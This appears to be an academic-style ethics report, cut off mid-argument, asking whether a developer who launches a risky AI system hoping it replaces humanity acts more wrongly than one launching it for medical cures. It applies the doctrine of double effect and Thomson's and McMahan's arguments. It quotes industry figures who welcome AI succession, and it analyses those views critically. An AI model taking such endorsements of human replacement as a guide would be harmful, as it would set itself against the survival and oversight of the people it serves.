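# Intention, permissibility and blame in risky AI development

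## Two developers, one system: the question and its terms

Some people who build advanced AI systems believe that those systems could kill everyone. Some of these developers dread that outcome but build the systems anyway because of what else they might do. A few others would welcome it. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a difference in people's aims can change what they are morally permitted to do, or only what others should think of them.

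Two imaginary developers have each built the same AI system, and each will launch it once, with no way to steer, correct or stop it afterwards. They have the same evidence, which supports a 10% chance that everyone dies and AI systems carry on without them, and a 90% chance of very large benefits, such as cures for major diseases. The first developer is a successionist, someone who believes that AI systems should replace humanity or who would welcome it if they did, and launches the system because of the 10% chance that this will happen. The second is a reluctant risk-taker, who launches it for the cures and hopes that humanity survives. This report calls the two developers the "matched pair" and calls the outcome in which human beings die out and AI systems carry on "replacement".

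With roughly eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of everyone's death amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. Both launches have the same expected deaths and the same expected cures. An observer who saw only the systems and their launches could not tell which developer was which. Do the two developers act equally wrongly?

The answer may depend on how bad the gamble is. If the benefits are large enough to make it permissible for the reluctant risk-taker to launch, the question is whether the successionist's aim makes an otherwise permissible launch wrong. If no cure could justify a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, both developers act wrongly whatever they hope for, and the question is whether the successionist commits the graver wrong. Someone could consistently hold that aims affect how grave a wrong is but never whether an act is wrong.

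### Successionists in the AI industry

Both characters have counterparts among real people, though nobody on record fits either description exactly.

Richard Sutton's stated views come closest to the first developer's. He won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable": no government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

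Sutton also approves of the transition he forecasts. He told Patel that people should be proud of bringing it about, and in *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he urged his audience to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has been more conditional about extinction. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Sutton considered the possibility that humanity was holding the universe back from being as good as it could be. If that were really true, he said, "I think it would be OK."

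Sutton is also a developer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. But he is a poor match for the successionist developer. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and a launch that might kill eight billion people without asking them would clearly be imposed.

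The evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page is second-hand. Most of it comes from Elon Musk, who testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he had co-founded. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and cited the quarrel with Page as the reason OpenAI existed, so he had reasons to tell the story vividly. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a milder version in his book *Life 3.0*, where, as Landymore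 notes, Page argues at Musk's birthday party that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark's account supports the claim that Page liked the idea of digital life, but it does not show that he was content for humans to die.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated how common such views are, and AI Frontiers' opinion essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) repeats his figures. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be better at surviving, so humanity should die out as almost every other species has. He thinks about 10% accept it because they believe AI will be morally better than people and the universe will improve if AI replaces them. These are one person's guesses, and the two groups may overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added to make 15%. A person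 can also be comfortable with extinction without building a system in order to cause it.

It would be hard to count the people in the industry who hold such views, since they have reasons to keep quiet. AI Frontiers mentions Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI who expressed such views online and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts. Others speak only anonymously. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told the reporter that humans need not survive, because something of the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text, and that he was "okay with it."

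### Developers who fear what they build

The evidence for reluctant risk-takers is much better, because several have described the situation under their own names. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ..." (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

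Two colleagues who had not resigned backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that concern among employees increases with seniority.

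Axios reports that some critics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit them. That suspicion is reasonable in general, especially with stock market listings in prospect, but it does not fit these statements well. Coxon was leaving and accused both of his employers of irresponsibility, and Hubinger said publicly that his own company lacked a plan for the central problem. Marks's remark about senior staff is weaker evidence than Hubinger's estimate, because it is one employee's report of what other people think.

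The reasons these developers give do not quite fit the matched pair. Marks attributes the decision to continue to a mixture of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise develop the technology less safely or abuse it. Coxon described a similar belief at Anthropic. He said that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Such a belief about what would happen if a developer held back could make a launch easier to justify, and a successionist could cite it as readily as anyone else. The matched pair leaves the race out so that the two developers differ only in their aims.

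The pair's 10% is also a stipulation. Hubinger's figure covers everything AI might do over a decade, and a single launch would carry only some of that risk. Still, 10% is not extreme by the field's standards. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems.

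### Permissibility, blame, intention and side effects

An act is permissible if the agent may do it. Otherwise it is impermissible, or wrong. Blame is a response to the agent for what their reasons for acting show about their attitude to other people. Someone can be open to blame for a permissible act. For example, a man acts permissibly if he visits his dying aunt only to secure a place in her will, but his niece may still think less of him.

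An agent's intention is what the agent aims at in acting, either as an end or as a means to one. Knowing that something will happen, or may happen, is not enough. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees as certain or possible but does not aim at. Someone who drives to work knows that the tyres will wear and that there is a small chance of hitting a cyclist, and intends neither. On these definitions replacement is a possible side effect of the reluctant risk-taker's launch, while the successionist intends it. (Successionists want different things, and for some of them "intends" needs more care.)

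"Permissible" has three senses, which are easy to confuse. An act can be permissible given the facts, given the agent's evidence, or given the agent's beliefs. Suppose a nurse gives a patient an injection from a vial that is labelled as the right drug but contains poison because of an undetectable error at the factory. Her act was impermissible given the facts but permissible given her evidence. Suppose a careless colleague misreads the label on a vial plainly marked as poison and injects a patient from it. His act was permissible given his beliefs but not given his evidence, since the label was there to read.

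In the factual sense, whether the launch was permissible depends on whether the system turns out to be harmless or kills everyone, so no one could use that standard when deciding whether to launch. The belief sense is too lenient, because it would permit a launch by a developer who had talked himself into thinking that the risk was zero. The evidence sense avoids both problems, so from here on "permissible" means permissible given the evidence available when the agent chooses.

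This choice leaves the main question open. Evidence settles how likely replacement and the cures are, but not whether permissibility depends on those likelihoods alone or also on which of the two outcomes the developer is trying to bring about.

### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known argument that aims matter is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm intentionally would not be. Discussions of the doctrine usually start with Thomas Aquinas on self-defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains. Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender might intend only the first. But he added that a defender who uses more violence than the defence requires acts unlawfully, however good the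 intention.

Later Catholic writers turned this into a test with four conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if all of the following hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
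4. There is a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

The first condition does not separate the matched pair, because switching on a computer system is the same kind of act whoever does it. The fourth does not separate them either, at least if one looks only at the stakes, because both developers accept the same chance of everyone's death for the same chance of cures. The reluctant risk-taker meets the second condition, but the successionist fails it by trying to bring about the deaths of everyone alive or an outcome that includes them. The third condition may also separate them. Extinction is not a means to cures, but a successionist who wants a better universe, and thinks that humanity has to disappear for it to arrive, sees extinction as a means to that good.

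The traditional form of the doctrine forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever good would follow. Many secular philosophers find a weaker form easier to take seriously. It holds that a justification strong enough for causing a harm as a side effect may be too weak for causing the same harm as a means to the same end. On this view, a large enough benefit could permit even intended killing, but it would have to be larger than the benefit needed to permit the same deaths as a side effect.

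Neither form automatically excuses the reluctant risk-taker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the doctrine as permitting any harm the agent did not intend. A doctor may not give a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain, because the harm is far out of proportion to the benefit. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. The doctrine would not excuse a developer who could cut the risk from 10% to 2% with another year of testing but launched today anyway.

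The doctrine also does not say that intending harm is always wrong. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a patient's life, even though she intends to remove the leg. The doctrine becomes controversial when the harm is grave and falls on innocent people who get nothing in return.

### The two bombers

Philosophers usually argue about the doctrine using the example of two wartime bomber pilots. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, gives a version in which almost everything is the same for both pilots. Both fight on the just side of a war. Each bombs a military facility, destroying it and the children's hospital beside it, and each raid wins the war. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and bombs the facility only because that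 is the best way to make an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital.

According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber's raid may be permissible if the military gain is large enough, but the terror bomber's is not. Many people agree when they first hear the case. Critics such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reply that the raids are either both permissible or both wrong, and that the pilots' aims bear on how to judge the pilots.

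McMahan, who defends the view that intention is relevant to permissibility, wrote in 2009 that most moral philosophers had accepted it until about forty years earlier, but that it had since probably become a minority position among them. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he had read submissions that dismissed it in a footnote. He notes that critics of the view can agree that intention sometimes affects whether an act is permissible, as when someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. They claim that in a wide range of ordinary cases, including killing, it does not.

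Like the matched pair of developers, the two bombers do outwardly the same thing for different reasons, which is the similarity that matters most here. But the children's deaths are certain, whereas replacement has a 10% chance. Both pilots also want victory in a just war, so the terror bomber's fault lies in his means, while the developers may disagree about what would count as a good result. We therefore cannot simply apply a verdict on the bombers to the developers.

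The dispute affects how a regulator should decide whether to allow a launch. If only risks and benefits bear on permissibility, the regulator could examine the system, the tests and the safeguards, and would have no reason in principle to ask about the founders' aims. If aims count in themselves, two otherwise identical applications could deserve different answers. AI Frontiers already proposes that the US government take aims into account by stopping beliefs that recommend human extinction from guiding AI development. Most of its argument, though, concerns what people with such beliefs might do, such as releasing a system that the public had voted to restrain. Someone who thinks that intentions never bear on permissibility could accept that argument, because it is about risk. It gives no reason to treat the matched pair differently, since their launches carry the same risk.

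## What each developer intends

The successionist in the matched pair launches because AI might replace humanity. But people who want that outcome can have quite different plans, and the doctrine of double effect applies to only some of those plans.

The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, points out that people intend their means even when they regret having to use them. Two of her examples suggest testing whether someone intends a harm by asking whether their plan would fail without it. In one, the driver of a runaway tram steers away from five workers and towards one. If that worker finds a foothold and survives, the driver has no reason to kill him, because the five are safe either way. In the other, a judge has an innocent man executed because a mob will otherwise kill five hostages. If the man proves hard to hang, the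 judge has to make sure that he dies some other way.

Neither developer in the matched pair could kill any survivors, because neither has any control after the launch. But we can still ask whether a developer's plan would have failed if people had survived.

### Four successionists

Here are four developers who might all say that they would be happy for AI to replace us:

- The misanthrope wants there to be no more human beings.
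- The land-clearer wants AI systems to have the Earth's land, energy and minerals, and wants people gone because they are using them.
- The enthusiast wants AI systems to flourish, and accepts that humanity may die out as a result.
- The unbothered developer wants the cures, just as the reluctant risk-taker does, but would not mind if humanity died out.

The misanthrope aims at extinction as an end. His view is more extreme than that of some philosophers, who believe the world would be better without people because human lives contain so much suffering or because humans destroy so much other life. Most of them think killing everyone would be terrible, and recommend that people stop having children. Even if the misanthrope cares only about the empty world and takes no pleasure in the killing, he intends the deaths as a means, because the launch can empty the world only by killing everyone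 alive.

The land-clearer intends extinction as a means from the start. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings with better lives. Its first premise is that morality gives us a strong reason to make the world much better for those who come later if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Its second is that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose. The land-clearer ignores the first premise's restriction to comparatively small sacrifices. A species that stops reproducing might meet that restriction, but the deaths of eight billion people in a single disaster would not.

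The enthusiast's plan would succeed completely if AI systems flourished and every human being lived, so extinction is a side effect of what he does. Many real successionists may be like him. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who want to hand the world over to AI, "Even if that means we go extinct." The words "even if" imply that they would accept extinction without aiming at it. Torres objects that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism but want "posthumans", transformed versions of people, to take over from our biological species. Someone in that group could want biological humanity to end without aiming at anyone's death, if people survive the transformation.

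The unbothered developer has the same aims as the reluctant risk-taker. Both launch to get the cures, and both plans succeed if the cures arrive. The two differ only in how they feel about the 10% risk.

So neither the enthusiast nor the unbothered developer intends extinction in the sense relevant to the doctrine of double effect. If their launches are worse than the reluctant risk-taker's, something else must explain why, such as their attitude to human life.

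Developers who do not intend harm can still be seriously to blame. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and imagines unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get orders for graves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers, and a defender of double effect need not find the merchants any less wicked. Earning a living cannot justify killing innocent people, whether as a means or as a side effect. An AI enthusiast whose hopes for the technology could not justify the risk would be in the same position as the merchants.

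### Where Sutton fits

Sutton's remarks mostly fit the enthusiast. He described to Patel a succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans, so it could happen without anyone dying. He values it as a move from living things, which reproduce without understanding how they work, to minds that other minds design. He also told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, which someone planning an extinction would be unlikely to say.

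Sutton's best-known remark about extinction was an answer to a hypothetical question. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the *Wall Street Journal* writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He then added that it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back.

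That answer fits the unbothered developer best, since it concerns how he would feel about someone else's decision. His condition resembles the land-clearer's reasoning because it treats humanity as a possible obstacle. But he offered it as a reason not to mind extinction, and he did not say that he builds AI to remove the obstacle. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes his goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He could achieve that without humanity going extinct.

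### The closeness problem

The land-clearer could say in her defence that she never aimed at anyone's death, only at freeing the resources, and that she would be satisfied if everyone moved to another planet. She seems to be right if the test is whether people's survival would defeat her plan, and the deaths then count as a side effect.

Foot illustrated the danger in this sort of defence with a story. A fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth, trapping the others behind him. Floodwater is rising, and the others have a stick of dynamite. In one version, the man will be rescued if they leave him alone. Suppose they blow him up and then say that they intended only to blast him out of the way, not to kill him. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for the doctrine to excuse them, because blowing a man to pieces is much too close to killing him for one to count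 as intended and the other as a side effect. But she also thought that defenders of the doctrine would have considerable difficulty in saying how close is too close.

Philosophers call this the closeness problem. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) uses an argument from Jonathan Bennett to explain how the problem threatens the doctrine's central example. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the enemy government surrenders. If they hid in deep shelters and came out afterwards, his plan would still have worked. Hardly any plan strictly requires that a person die, so if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the doctrine forbids almost nothing.

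The natural reply is that killing people is so close to making them appear dead that the bomber must count as intending both. McMahan points out that this reasoning also applies to some killings in self-defence. If someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flamethrower at close range, many followers of Aquinas hold that she may use it, because she intends to stop the attacker and only foresees that he will die. But burning him is about as close to killing him as bombing civilians is to killing them, so if closeness means that the bomber intends to kill, it means that the defender does too.

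We also cannot safely rely on our sense of what someone "really" intends. Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes his research, gives the example of a person who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a worker. We may feel that this person intended the worker's death, although we would not say so of someone who diverted the trolley in the same way to save five people. Most of us strongly disapprove of the land-clearer, so our feeling that she intends the deaths is weak evidence that she does.

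### Quinn's repair

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a version of the doctrine that does not require showing that the agent intended the harm itself. In his terms, agency is direct when the agent intentionally involves people in something to advance a goal, and that involvement harms them. It is indirect when the agent planned nothing for the people harmed, or when what the agent planned for them played no part in the harm. Direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm, though a large enough benefit can still justify it.

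Quinn's version clearly covers the terror bomber. Even if the bomber says he doesn't intend the civilians to die, he certainly intends his bombs to hit them, and that is what kills them.

Suppose the land-clearer states her aim as "AI in control of all resources" and insists that deaths are no part of it. "All resources" includes the farmland, water and power stations that people depend on, and AI cannot control all of these unless people lose control of them. She therefore intends to take these resources from people, and they die because she takes them. That looks like direct agency. The case is different for a developer who wants AI to control only the asteroids, which nobody is using. He foresees that an accident in moving one might kill everyone on Earth, but his plan does not involve people.

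The land-clearer does not fit Quinn's reasoning perfectly. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The terror bomber makes use of civilians because he needs them as targets. The land-clearer does not need people and would have preferred an empty planet. She presumes that their land and food are available to her, which may or may not be as serious an insult. Still, unlike the enthusiast's plan, hers requires her to do something to them.

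### McMahan's reply to Quinn

McMahan considered Quinn's proposal the most promising in the literature, but argued that it sorts some cases wrongly. In one case, you ask your wealthy uncle to run out in a storm and roll up your car windows. You ignore a one-in-a-million risk of lightning, and lightning kills him. He died because you involved him in your plan, so Quinn's definition appears to count this as harmful direct agency, which is far too harsh. In a second version, you want the fortune he has left you and send him out hoping that lightning will strike. This version does seem open to a special objection. Both versions have the same chain of causes, and Quinn's definition puts them in the same class.

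Quinn answered cases like the first by applying the doctrine only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. But asking an uncle to close some car windows violates no right, so the restricted doctrine applies to neither the innocent nephew nor the scheming one. In a similar example from McMahan, a passer-by finds an accident victim and could reasonably refuse to help because of a small risk of catching a fatal disease. She is willing to take that risk, but then notices the victim's organ donor card and leaves him to die because two of her friends need transplants. McMahan thinks her reason makes her conduct specially objectionable even if the victim had no right to her help.

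He therefore proposed a revised doctrine. There is a stronger moral presumption against an act if the agent strictly intends it to have an effect on someone that meets one of these conditions:

1. The effect is itself bad for that person.
2. The agent believes that the effect is bad for that person under some other description.
3. The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause that person significant harm or a high probability of it.

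McMahan faults the scheming nephew but not the innocent one, because the scheming nephew intends to expose his uncle to the risk of death, and McMahan treats exposure to such a risk as bad in itself. The innocent nephew intends only that his uncle go outside, which carries a tiny risk.

The land-clearer fails under the second and third conditions. She knows that if AI controls all resources, people control none, and she expects people with nothing to die. McMahan would treat her intention as morally equivalent to intending the deaths. Another developer might want AI to control everything but sincerely expect it to look after everyone. He would intend people to lose power over their own lives, which is plausibly bad for them, but his intention would not be equivalent to intending their deaths.

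McMahan also allows that some facts, including consent, cancel the presumption. If everyone freely agreed to hand over control, the special objection would disappear. Sutton's wish for change to be voluntary could therefore matter a great deal if he acted on it.

### Acceptance, hope and motive

McMahan's revision does not cover the enthusiast, who intends nothing for people. But it would be misleading to say that the enthusiast merely foresees their deaths. Roughley's *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* gives a better account, using the example of Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk and knows that she is risking a terrible hangover. If she is even minimally rational, she has accepted the risk as well as predicting it, because she chose the drunkenness and the risk as a package.

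On Roughley's account, a developer aims at the part of the package whose prospect she takes as her reason for choosing the whole, and accepts the rest. The reluctant risk-taker does not aim at anyone's death, but she has chosen a package that includes the risk of it, and she cannot treat any resulting deaths as something that merely happened.

A developer can accept a consequence reluctantly, indifferently or gladly. In Roughley's terms, a person who also wants an accepted consequence for its own sake welcomes it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone at a big AI lab who accepted one reluctantly. He expected humanity to lose power permanently to a superintelligent AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. A colleague might welcome the same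 loss of power, and bringing it about need not be the aim of either person's work.

Roughley does not think the difference between aiming at a result and accepting it matters morally as much as the doctrine of double effect claims. But his account of the difference is useful even to people who reject that conclusion, because it separates intention from hope. We can hope for things we do nothing to cause. His character Polly hopes a party in a distant country wins an election because its policies would reduce poverty, although she knows it would also introduce repressive measures. She accepts the repression without hoping for it, and she intends neither result because she is only watching the news.

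A developer can likewise hope for replacement without intending it. Suppose she privately hopes for replacement but launches for the cures, and would have launched just as readily if replacement had been impossible. Her hope then played no part in the decision. If she had counted replacement as a second reason to launch, she would have intended both results. Other people, and perhaps the developer herself, may find it very hard to tell whether replacement was one of her reasons.

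Intention also differs from motive, which is what moves someone to adopt an aim. Greed, pity and curiosity are motives. Two developers might both intend artificial minds to replace people, one out of contempt for people and the other out of compassion for those minds. Compassion could also lead a third developer to work on cures. The doctrine of double effect concerns what developers are trying to bring about, so a kind motive does not change whether they intend the deaths.

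### Aiming at something unlikely

The successionist can intend replacement even though it has only a 10% chance in the matched pair, because people often intend things that they think unlikely. A poor marksman who fires at a distant target intends to hit it, even if he expects to miss nine times out of ten. McMahan says the same about the scheming nephew who sends his uncle out into the storm. If lightning strikes the uncle, the nephew's intention "has, improbably, been fulfilled". A nephew who sent his uncle out only to keep the car dry, but hoped that lightning would strike him, would not have intended the death, because he did not send his uncle out in order to get him killed.

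From here on, "the successionist" means a developer who builds and launches the system to bring about replacement. He may want extinction for its own sake, as the misanthrope does, or to make room for AI, as the land-clearer does. To avoid the closeness problem, suppose that he openly includes everyone's death in his plan. He would consider it a failure if AI systems flourished alongside living people, and he would not have launched without the 10% chance of replacement. Few real successionists seem to be like this, but the doctrine of double effect applies most clearly to him. If even his intention cannot make a launch wrong, the doctrine gives no reason to think that the enthusiast's attitude could.

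## Thomson's argument: an agent need not look inward to learn what is permitted

Suppose the cures are valuable enough to make the reluctant risk-taker's launch permissible. The successionist launches an identical system in order to kill everyone. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's view of intention, his launch is permissible too, although he is a much worse person.

Thomson defended that view in *Self-Defense* (1991) with the examples of a bomber pilot and a husband called Alfred. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (1999), she added the example of a doctor while rejecting two moral arguments against letting doctors help patients to die.

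### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town in a villainous enemy country. The town contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and the pilot asks us whether he may drop the bombs. Suppose we reply that he may if he would be aiming at the factory and only foreseeing the children's deaths, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrorise the enemy. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. She finds it incredible that the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for the intention he would have.

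We can set out her argument in three steps:

1. If an agent's aim can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, then an agent who wants to know whether she may act will sometimes have to find out what her aim would be.
2. An agent never has to find out what her aim would be in order to know whether she may act.
3. Therefore an agent's aim cannot make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Promises to act only with a certain aim are an exception to the second premise, but both sides set them aside.

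The premise has some appeal when the agent is an AI developer. If she asked an ethics board whether she could launch a system, the board would want to know how likely the system was to kill people, how good the tests were and which diseases it might cure. The board would certainly be alarmed to hear that she hoped everyone would die, but much of the alarm would be about whether to trust her test results. That concern doesn't distinguish the two developers in the matched pair, because they have the same evidence.

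McMahan rejects the second premise. He points out that most people throughout history have seen nothing odd in telling others that a bad aim could make their act wrong. He agrees that people shouldn't normally work out what is permissible by inspecting their intentions, because someone who wants to act permissibly usually has no settled intention until she has decided what is permissible. But the terror bomber already intends to kill the children in order to frighten the enemy. He can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and McMahan would tell him that he may not.

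The successionist could ask the same question about his own reason and get the same answer. Thomson could agree that his reason is terrible. But the successionist might then ask whether he may launch at all, and we would still need to answer that question.

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood would tell the pilot that he may drop the bombs, but not with the intention of killing the children. The pilot can understand this advice without predicting what he will intend. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, tests the advice on a bomber whom nobody can replace, and who has learned all his life that killing the enemy's children is worthwhile. This man could in principle come to aim at destroying the factory instead, but he would need time and effort to see why he should, and the raid must happen now, so he can't use advice to change his aim. If we tell him to stay at home, his side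 loses a justified raid because of what he would have been thinking.

Markoč agrees with Thomson that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, but he doubts that the oddness of looking inward can prove it. People who believe that intentions matter may not find it odd, and those who find it odd may simply be expressing their belief that intentions don't matter. Some professionals also look inward routinely. Markoč cites interviews with 18 Australian palliative care specialists, who agreed almost unanimously that their intentions mattered when they sedated dying patients. They considered those intentions when judging whether their actions were permissible. Their training had taught them the doctrine of double effect, so their agreement is poor evidence that the doctrine is true, but it counts against Thomson's suggestion that nobody could really think this way.

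### The doctor who wants her patient dead

Thomson imagines a dying patient in terrible pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he desperately wants it. The only doctor available would inject it to kill him out of revenge. According to the doctrine of double effect, she may not inject it, so the patient must go on suffering. Thomson thinks this cannot be right. The doctor's reason shows something morally bad about her, but it does not make the injection wrong.

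In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon retells the case with a doctor who gives the drug while "relishing the thought that this will be the last of him". Scanlon says the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty. Relish alone would not violate the doctrine of double effect, because a doctor who injects to relieve pain and enjoys the thought that the patient will die is welcoming a side effect. Thomson's vengeful doctor is the harder case for the doctrine because she injects in order to kill.

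In *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Cavanaugh (2016) replies that the vengeful doctor is in a moral dilemma of her own making. She does wrong whether she kills her patient for revenge or leaves him in pain. Thomson rejects such dilemmas because she thinks nobody can be obliged to do two things that they cannot do together. Cavanaugh answers that both obligations bind the doctor now because she could once have avoided coming to hate her patient. He cites Aquinas, who wrote that a man with a duty to give alms does wrong whether he gives out of vanity or gives nothing, but thought the man could escape the dilemma by dropping his bad intention.

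Cavanaugh's reply makes the doctrine consistent, but the patient suffers for the doctor's past failings. One wrong choice can also be worse than another. Relieving the pain of a man who is begging for relief seems better than leaving him in agony, whatever the doctor feels about him. If Cavanaugh accepted that, he would be recommending an injection he calls impermissible.

Still, the patient in Thomson's most persuasive example has asked for the drug, and an earlier death may not be bad for him. Neither is true of the eight billion people whom a launch would endanger. Scanlon recognizes this limitation and returns to bombing. If a military commander described a raid that would kill civilians and asked the prime minister whether it was permissible, the prime minister would not say that it depended on the commander's intentions. The civilians have not consented, and their deaths are plainly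 bad for them, so Thomson's argument does not need a consenting victim.

### Alfred and the cure he thinks is poison

Alfred's wife is dying, and he wants her to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison to give her, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson asks whether Alfred may give it to her and answers "Surely yes", because his wife needs it to live.

McMahan objects that Alfred's case is a poor test of whether aims matter because Alfred has a false belief as well as a malicious aim. Suppose Alfred loved his wife and wanted to save her, but reasonably believed that the stuff was poison. Thomson would still have to say that he may give it to her, because she thinks that permissibility depends on the facts and not on what the agent believes. In the evidence sense of "permissible", a husband with good evidence that something is poison may not give it to his wife, whether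 he loves or hates her. Alfred's case therefore can't show that aims are irrelevant in the sense that applies to the matched pair.

We can repair the case by giving Alfred accurate information. Suppose his wife has an incurable illness that leaves her in agony and unable to make decisions. A new drug cures nine in ten patients and kills the rest, and a loving husband could reasonably take that risk on her behalf. Alfred knows all this and gives her the drug because of the one-in-ten chance that it will kill her.

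This Alfred closely resembles the successionist. Both know the odds and gamble with other people's lives because they want the bad outcome. But it is tempting to say that he is permitted to give her the drug, since she is just as likely to recover as she would be if he loved her.

McMahan's second reply works better against the repaired case than against Thomson's own. He would say that Alfred may give his wife the drug with an acceptable aim, but not in order to kill her. If the drug is cheap and has no better use, Alfred may be obliged to give it with such an aim. Thomson stipulates that Alfred will give it only to kill her. McMahan answers that what Alfred may do depends on his options, and that his unwillingness to give the drug with an acceptable aim cannot make another option permissible. Similarly, a thief who is willing to steal either your wallet or your car, but not to leave you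 alone, still may not steal the wallet.

This reply avoids Cavanaugh's dilemma because Alfred has an innocent option throughout. The successionist has one too, since they know about the cures and could launch for their sake. Philosophers disagree about whether people can choose their reasons in this way, and Scanlon's development of Thomson's argument depends partly on the claim that people can't.

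McMahan's position distinguishes two acts within a single launch. The successionist may launch, but he may not launch-in-order-to-kill-everyone. Thomson admits that this distinction could be true even though it would sound odd as advice to Alfred. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a reason for drawing it. She follows Aquinas in holding that an agent's intention helps determine what kind of act the agent performs. On this account, the successionist is trying to kill everyone and the reluctant risk-taker is trying to cure diseases, even if they press identical buttons. So an adviser who asked about their aims would be finding out what they proposed to do.

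That makes the adviser's question less strange. But the people at risk could still ask whether either developer may press the button, and they would gain nothing from learning that there were two kinds of act.

### Bad people and wrong acts

Thomson also tries to explain why so many people disagree with her. In the 1999 paper she says they fail to separate whether an act is permitted from whether doing it reveals the agent to be a bad person. In *Self-Defense* she had suggested that some people think of morality as nothing more than instructions for being virtuous, a view she called "a kind of moral solipsism".

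*Self-Defense* turns this diagnosis into a second argument:

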